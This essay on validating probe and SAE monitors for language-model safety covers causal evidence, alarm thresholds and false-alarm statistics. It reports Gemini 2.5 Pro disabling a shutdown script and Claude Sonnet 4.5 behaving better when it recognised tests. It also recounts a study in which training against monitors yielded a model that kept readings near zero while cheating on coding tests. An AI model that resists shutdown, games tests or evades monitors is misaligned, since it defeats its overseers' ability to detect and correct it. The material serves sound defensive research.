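There is some evidence that causal signals move. Duan cites work showing that the internal structures behind refusal can shift when developers fine-tune a model, and Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. Duan's study itself doesn't identify which internal directions moved. His most stable probes were for unsafe requests that resemble safe ones, and refusal has one of the best-known causal directions. However, these probes learned to classify prompts, and Duan didn't test whether the models used the directions the probes read,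 so their stability doesn't show that causal signals last longer.

A developer who selected a signal for its causal effects would therefore have to repeat the intervention after each update to see whether the model still uses the signal, and repeat the threshold check to see whether the alarm still goes off at the right level. An operator who only needs a working alarm may find it simpler to retrain the probe on the new version.

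### Probes that survive a shift

Many distribution shifts preserve the correlation between a probe's signal and its target. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models lists of eight names, each paired with a task, then distracting text and a question about one of the names. The models often gave the wrong task even when a probe could decode the right one from their activations.

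The researchers used this disagreement to predict the model's mistakes. They scored each answer by the probe's confidence, and made the score negative when the probe and the model disagreed. Across 16 models, the score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence achieved. The probe's confidence by itself had almost no advantage, because the probe was often confidently right when the model was wrong.

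They then froze the probes for six models and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction. The probes' advantage over the models' confidence remained positive for all six models under each change and averaged 0.100. With two changes at once, it remained positive for five of the six. A frozen probe can therefore keep its advantage when the prompts change, although both the probe and the model's confidence may still get worse.

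The experiment is weaker evidence that a signal without a causal role can survive. Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight models towards the task that the probe had detected, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. Random edits of equal size corrected far fewer mistakes. The probe may therefore have been detecting something close to what the models use. The task was also artificial, with single-token answers, and unrelated to dangerous behaviour.

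Other probes succeeded even though nobody had selected them by intervention. Smith and colleagues' linear probe was nearly perfect on new jailbreaks, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes carried over from simple false statements to most of the models with hidden goals, and Duan's probes still worked on nearly all the quantised versions. Developers can't tell from these successes alone whether a monitor will still work after the next change, especially since monitors can become less reliable when people optimise inputs or training against them.

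Some failures also have little to do with whether a signal is causal. The Gemini probe that used a plain average missed attacks in long prompts because harmless text diluted its score. Averaging a causal signal over the same text could have diluted it just as much.

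## What causal evidence does a monitor need?

Causal support for a monitor can mean two things. The first is that the state of concern reliably changes the monitor's reading, as falling air pressure changes a barometer's. Detection depends on this link. The second is that changing what the monitor reads would change the model's behaviour, which is necessary for steering.

In the model with two noisy copies of a hidden state z, for example, z reliably changes coordinate a, but no later layer uses a. There is therefore good causal evidence that a monitor can detect z by reading a, but none that changing a would steer the model.

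A monitor's reading should also stay the same when anything other than the monitored property changes. Suppose a probe's score rises for lies, but also for any conversation about lying. If the two always occur together in the test set, the probe will look perfect. To separate them, a researcher can change whether a statement is a lie while keeping the topic fixed, then do the reverse. This is a causal experiment, but it only requires changing the model's inputs, not editing its activations.

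Steering is more demanding because it requires researchers to separate a concept from its neighbours. Suppose a model has one coordinate d for deception and another, t, for topic, but researchers can measure only two mixtures of them:

m₁ = d + t

m₂ = d − t

The mixing doesn't stop a classifier from recovering deception exactly, as (m₁ + m₂)/2. But raising m₁ by 1 raises both d and t by a half, so steering with m₁ changes the topic too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that classification can tolerate a linear mixture like this one, while steering needs a method that keeps the concept's subspace separate from the others. So although they want more causal evidence in interpretability, they ask for less of it when the goal is detection.

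### A toy audit with known answers

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested both links in a small artificial network. The network compresses 32 input variables into eight numbers and is trained to reconstruct the variables from them. Each variable is zero 95% of the time, so several can share the same space and rarely interfere with each other. The network learned to represent 22 of the variables and dropped the other ten. Because Bal controlled the inputs, he could switch on one variable by itself and see what responded, which nobody can do with deception in a real language model.

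Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the eight numbers. Researchers usually credit an SAE with finding a known variable if one of its features points in nearly the same direction as the variable, and Bal set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.90. Bal also paired each of the 22 variables with its closest feature and ran three more checks. The first tested whether the feature became active when the variable was switched on. The second tested whether ablating the feature reduced the network's output for that variable more than for the others. The third tested whether forcing the feature on raised the output for that variable when the variable was switched off.

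Bal treats ablation as validation for reading, which a monitor needs, and forced activity as validation for writing, which steering needs. Simply checking whether a feature activates is already quite informative for an alarm, because a feature that stays at zero can't trigger one. But a feature that passes this check can still make a poor alarm if it is also active for many other variables.

In an SAE that Bal had deliberately made worse, 17 of the 22 paired features (77%) were inert, never active in 500 tests with their variable switched on. The 22 pairs were only the closest matches available, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 inert features as having passed the 0.90 bar. In the abstract, however, Bal describes the inert features as up to 77% of those that passed.

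Bal later retrained both SAEs with tighter control over randomness. In the worse one, 18 features now met the threshold, and three of them (17%) were inert. In the better one, all 22 met it, and two (9%) were inert. The inert features could not be identified from their directions, since the two in the better SAE had cosine similarities of at least 0.9997.

### Features that can steer but can't detect

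The inert features in the better SAE came from the way the network saves space. It had stored some pairs of variables along a single line, pointing in opposite directions. For one pair, call the directions v and −v. The SAE learned one feature for the whole line, with an activity of roughly:

activity = max(0, v·h)

The feature is active whenever the variable at v is on, because v·h is then positive. When the variable at −v is on, v·h is negative and the feature's activity is zero, so an alarm on this feature would never detect that variable, although the feature's direction matches it almost perfectly.

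When Bal steered by forcing the activity to a negative value, however, the output for the second variable rose 310 times as much as the other variables' outputs moved on average. Five pairs across the two SAEs showed this pattern, with ratios of 143 to 310 for steering and exactly zero for ablation. A developer who tested these features only by steering would have approved them for a monitor that could never raise an alarm.

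The steering test used negative activity, which the SAE never produces, so it tested the line rather than the feature as it normally operates. A linear probe that read v·h would detect the second variable as a strongly negative score. The blind spot therefore comes from how the SAE turns activations into feature activity, and a developer with labelled examples could avoid it by using a probe.

The opposite case, a feature that detects well but can't steer, could hardly appear in this experiment. The network computes its output directly from the SAE's reconstruction, so a well-matched feature nearly always affects the output when active. Galeone and colleagues found such a feature in a real model. It was a feature for invented names that was active on most of them but had no effect on refusals.

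### What the toy model leaves open

Bal's percentages are weak evidence about production SAEs. Bal tested the true variables one at a time, but in a real language model many are active at once and nobody has a list of them. The later results also come from only one training run for each SAE. Opposite pairs may be more or less common in large models than in the network Bal tested.

Bal tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an old model with about 124 million parameters. For each of 83 concepts, Bal took eight texts that contained the concept and eight that didn't, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched features was inert. One in seven is compatible with a true rate of inert features anywhere from under 1% to about 58%. A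 single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so either the SAE or the estimated directions separated the concepts badly.

Bal cites better evidence from Chanin and colleagues, who found that features in production SAEs can fail to activate on cases they should cover when a more specialised feature activates instead. Bal's easiest check also applies here. Before relying on a feature, a developer can collect texts that contain the concept and count how often the feature activates.

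### The case for judging tools by their results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks a proxy task, one measurable on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards a real safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", though he wants a portfolio of methods rather than a single safeguard.

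The team's best argument is its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned far more by comparing them with probes on real tasks. Smith and colleagues, from the same team, add that an approximate account of a model may be enough to detect one that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They also doubt that a model has one true set of concepts to find, so a monitor that depends on finding the true features might never be built.

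Pragmatic research can still test causal explanations, for example by changing a few words in a prompt without intervening on activations. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

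Another of the team's examples is harder to interpret. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, apparently because the model recognised the tests. The researchers then subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team treats this as a success for simple steering, but admits in a footnote that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment. In that case, the edit could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Task performance doesn't show which explanation is right, so using the 8% to estimate how the model would normally behave requires more causal evidence.

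### The case for causal claims

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say exactly which quantity a claim is about and which intervention would measure it. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of claim. The first rung covers correlations, the second covers the effects of interventions, and the third covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

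A successful probe shows that researchers can predict refusal from a layer. A successful edit shows that changing that layer affects refusal on the prompts they tested. Neither result shows that they have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues applied the ladder to 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to say more than the evidence supports. That figure depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which researchers in the field may use only out of habit.

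They reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a tool would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team gives a very similar warning. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

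The two sides disagree more about the remedy. The DeepMind team recommends that researchers try to refute their own results and test them on different data. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which a result should generalise, so that they know what to check and which failure to expect. Stating the conditions would be very useful if anyone could verify them in a large language model, but this is often impractical. Joshi and colleagues concede that evidence for the top rung is "exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice".

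Researchers can't learn whether two things are separate unless they observe one changing without the other. If every lie in a dataset follows an instruction to role-play, they need to add honest role-play and lies without role-play to tell which of the two a monitor detects. Pragmatists have little reason to object to this requirement.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, raises a different objection to the pragmatic programme. It argues that researchers who judge interpretability tools by safety metrics will end up keeping whatever improves the metric and losing interest in how models work. One of its examples is a tool that describes activations in words, like the verbaliser Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. Such a tool might do well on a task while describing thoughts that the activations don't contain. This argument supports funding research into how models work,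 but it doesn't justify switching off a monitor that works.

### Does task success carry over to hidden intent?

The pragmatic case is strongest for misuse, where the proxy can be almost identical to the real goal. For hidden intent, researchers have to rely on models they instructed or trained to deceive. The DeepMind team holds research on specially built models to a higher standard, because those models may have quirks that don't generalise. The same concern applies to the best deception results so far, including Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on models with trained-in goals.

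Causal experiments have this problem too. An intervention on a model that researchers trained to hide a goal can show how that model hides it, but another model could hide its goals differently. More interventions on the same model would make that explanation more certain, but wouldn't show that it applies to other models. Testing a probe on many models that came to deceive in different ways might be more informative about hidden intent than a complete causal account of one of them.

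### The necessity check

A stricter proposal would require every safety probe to pass a necessity check before anyone relies on it. The researcher erases the probe's direction at every token and measures whether the behaviour becomes less common. If it doesn't, the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the behaviour. The argument for the check is that a confounded probe can have a high AUROC and even steer successfully, so neither result shows that the model relies on the probe's direction.

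Requiring that an intervention on a signal change the model's behaviour would rule out some signals that are useful for monitoring. Coordinate a in the two-copy model would fail this test, although it predicts lies well. A probe could also fail because the model keeps a second copy of the information. For misuse, it isn't clear which behaviour should change, because a request for malware is still one however the model responds.

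The check can also approve a bad monitor. Recall the probe s + 4c, which gives a superficial cue c four times as much weight as the real signal of harm, s. Suppose the model refuses whenever s is positive, which happens for 84% of harmful prompts. Erasing the probe's direction replaces s with:

s′ = (16s − 4c)/17

The model now refuses only 77% of harmful prompts. A large enough experiment would detect this drop, and the probe would pass. But the probe becomes a poor detector once the cue appears at random.

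Failing the check is therefore a good reason to use matched inputs to look for a confound, but not to discard the probe. The check is better suited to claims about control, such as the claim that erasing a direction will prevent a behaviour. It is also useful when someone treats the absence of alerts from a monitor as evidence of safety.

### What a quiet monitor shows

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems where it could cheat by writing a program that passed the one test it saw without solving the problem. Hidden tests showed when this happened. The training penalised high readings from a monitor, which was either an activation probe or one of two estimates of how early the model had settled on its answer. All three monitors had passed an earlier test on stored examples, with AUROCs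 between 0.73 and 0.78.

For the two monitors of early answers, the median reading at the end of training was zero in all six runs. The model cheated on 9 to 16% of its final attempts in three runs and on 88 to 94% in the other three, even though runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seeds. Training had produced models that kept the reading low while still cheating, so a reading of zero didn't show whether a model cheated occasionally or on most attempts, and only the hidden tests revealed the difference.

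The probe failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the model's code, but during training they read it after an extra question and answer, where its score hardly varied. Its readings were practically zero from the first recorded step, while the model ended up cheating on 95 to 97% of attempts in all three runs. The probe looked like a complete success from its readings alone. Running a few known examples of cheating through the training setup would probably have exposed the mistake on the first day.

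Three runs per monitor on one fairly small model are too few to show how often this happens. Training also rewarded low monitor readings, a pressure that doesn't arise when a monitor is used only for observation. But any monitor could fail to fire if its probe is read in the wrong place, and Bal's inert features show that a detector can fail to fire even without training against it.

Acting on an alarm requires different evidence from treating the absence of alarms as a sign of safety. A person can investigate the case an alarm flags, so alarms can be very useful even if the monitor catches only half of all cheating. But a claim of safety also covers everything the monitor might have missed, so it depends on how well the monitor detects the kind of misbehaviour that might be present.

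Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden plan, and a 50% chance that the monitor can detect plans of that kind. If it can, assume that it will sound sooner or later. If it can't, it will stay quiet forever. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of a hidden plan after a very long silence is:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

Another million readings without an alarm wouldn't lower this figure, but better evidence that the monitor works would. If the developer were 90% sure that the monitor could detect such plans, the figure would be about 1.1% after the same readings.

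The necessity check is most relevant to monitoring when the monitor raises no alarm. The lack of an alarm would be strong evidence of safety if the behaviour couldn't happen without the signal. If researchers erase the signal and the behaviour continues, they have shown that it can happen without the signal, at least in an edited model. The two may still occur together in ordinary runs, so an alarm remains useful, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of safety.

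### Testing a deception probe, step by step

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets out what developers have to establish before a probe's score justifies an alarm. The weakest claim is that activations contain readable information about the target. A stronger claim is that the probe adds something to a monitor that reads the text available at the same moment. The strongest is that the alarm works at a threshold the developers chose in advance. Gao tested probes in four settings, and none of them met the standard for the strongest claim.

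Suppose a company's coding agent sometimes claims that its software tests passed when they didn't. The company trains a linear probe on true and false reports, and the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on new examples.

The company should start by defining the target, because "deception" is too vague to label. It could choose reports in which the agent claims all the tests passed although its log records a failure. It also has to decide which activation the probe reads (here, the one at the end of the report), what an alarm does (it sends the task to a person before anyone uses the code) and what counts as one case (each task, however many attempts the agent makes). This target leaves out honest mistakes and hidden plans, so success at detecting it wouldn't support any claim about them.

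The next step is to compare the probe with a text monitor that has the same report and log. For this target, a short script that searches the log for failures might work almost perfectly, in which case the company wouldn't need a probe. For harder targets, a probe can still be worth having, because real text monitors miss things and cost money.

Adding activations to a text monitor can greatly improve detection. In Gao's test on high-stakes inputs, it raised a simple word-based monitor's detection rate from 38% to 64% at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. For predicting refusals, it raised a stronger text monitor's rate from 61% to 72%. It didn't help on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents encounter malicious instructions in tool results.

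If the probe survives the comparison, the company can build matched inputs. It takes one task and changes a single line of the log, so that the report "all tests passed" is true in one version and false in the other. The reading should rise when the report is false. But the probe might simply react to the word "failed" in the log, so the company repeats the comparison with a report that says one test failed. Now the failure in the log makes the report true. The useful measure is:

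effect of the failure when the report says "passed" − effect of the failure when the report says "one failed"

A probe that detects false reports gets a clearly positive result, while one that only reacts to the word "failed" gets about zero, because the failure raises both readings equally.

The company can also create tasks where a test failed but the log wrongly shows that it passed. The agent's report is then false, but the agent has no way to know. If the probe's score still rises, the probe is probably detecting something other than a knowing falsehood. The agent should write some of these reports itself, since activations on a sentence supplied by a researcher may differ from activations on the agent's own lie.

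Only then should the company lock the threshold, using harmless tasks that it didn't use for training. Suppose it uses the highest score among m independent harmless tasks as the threshold. The chance that all m scores fall below the level that a share α of harmless tasks would exceed is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most α, the company needs:

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

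Showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 5% takes 59 harmless tasks, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as separate tasks, because they tend to go wrong in the same way. In one of Gao's settings, where agents used business software, there were only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly doesn't count the lack of false alarms as a success.

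The company also has to measure the detection rate at the locked threshold, because AUROC doesn't show it. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, one of Gao's probes caught none of the 38 AgentDojo cases with an unsafe attempt, despite an AUROC of 0.92. In another experiment, a different training method lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its detection rate from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The probe with the higher AUROC can therefore be the worse monitor. Gao tried the training method after seeing the test results, and a version for a stricter threshold did worse, so the experiment doesn't show that the method is reliable.

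The coding company also needs to test its probe on enough false reports. If the probe catches 60 out of 80, its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 83%. That might be good enough for choosing which tasks to send to a reviewer, but it would be a poor reason to stop reviewing the rest.

With the threshold still locked, the company tests the probe on shifted data, such as unfamiliar programming languages, longer logs and the next version of the agent, since probes can become outdated. On AgentDojo, Gao's main activation probe had a false alarm rate of 19% at a threshold meant to keep it below 10%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce that many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time. Results for each kind of task also matter, because at the stricter threshold, every correct alarm in that experiment came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service,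 so the overall detection rate was almost no guide to performance on the other tasks.

None of this has required an edit to the agent's activations. Whether the company needs one depends on what it wants to claim:

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The probe catches most false test reports of the kinds tested | None beyond the tests above |
| Acting on the alarms improves results | A comparison of tasks with and without the response |
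| Steering against the probe's direction makes reports honest | Steering that reduces false reports without other damage, compared with random edits of equal size |
| The agent uses this signal when it makes a false report | Ablation and patching, with a search for other copies |
| A quiet probe means that the report is true | High detection rates on every relevant kind of false report, and determined attempts to find false reports with low readings |

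Acting on an accurate monitor's warnings doesn't always improve results. Gao cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that lowered an agent's success rate when the system acted on its warnings. A company could test whether stopping flagged tasks helps by letting some of them continue in a closed test environment and comparing their results with those of similar tasks that it stopped.

Suppose the company also erases the probe's direction, and the agent makes just as many false reports as before. The company should then drop any plan to fix the agent by editing that direction. It can keep the alarm, because the experiment doesn't change the detection rate it measured on ordinary runs. But the agent may be able to make a false report without the signal, so the company now has a specific reason to keep checking the logs for a random sample of tasks that didn't trigger the alarm.
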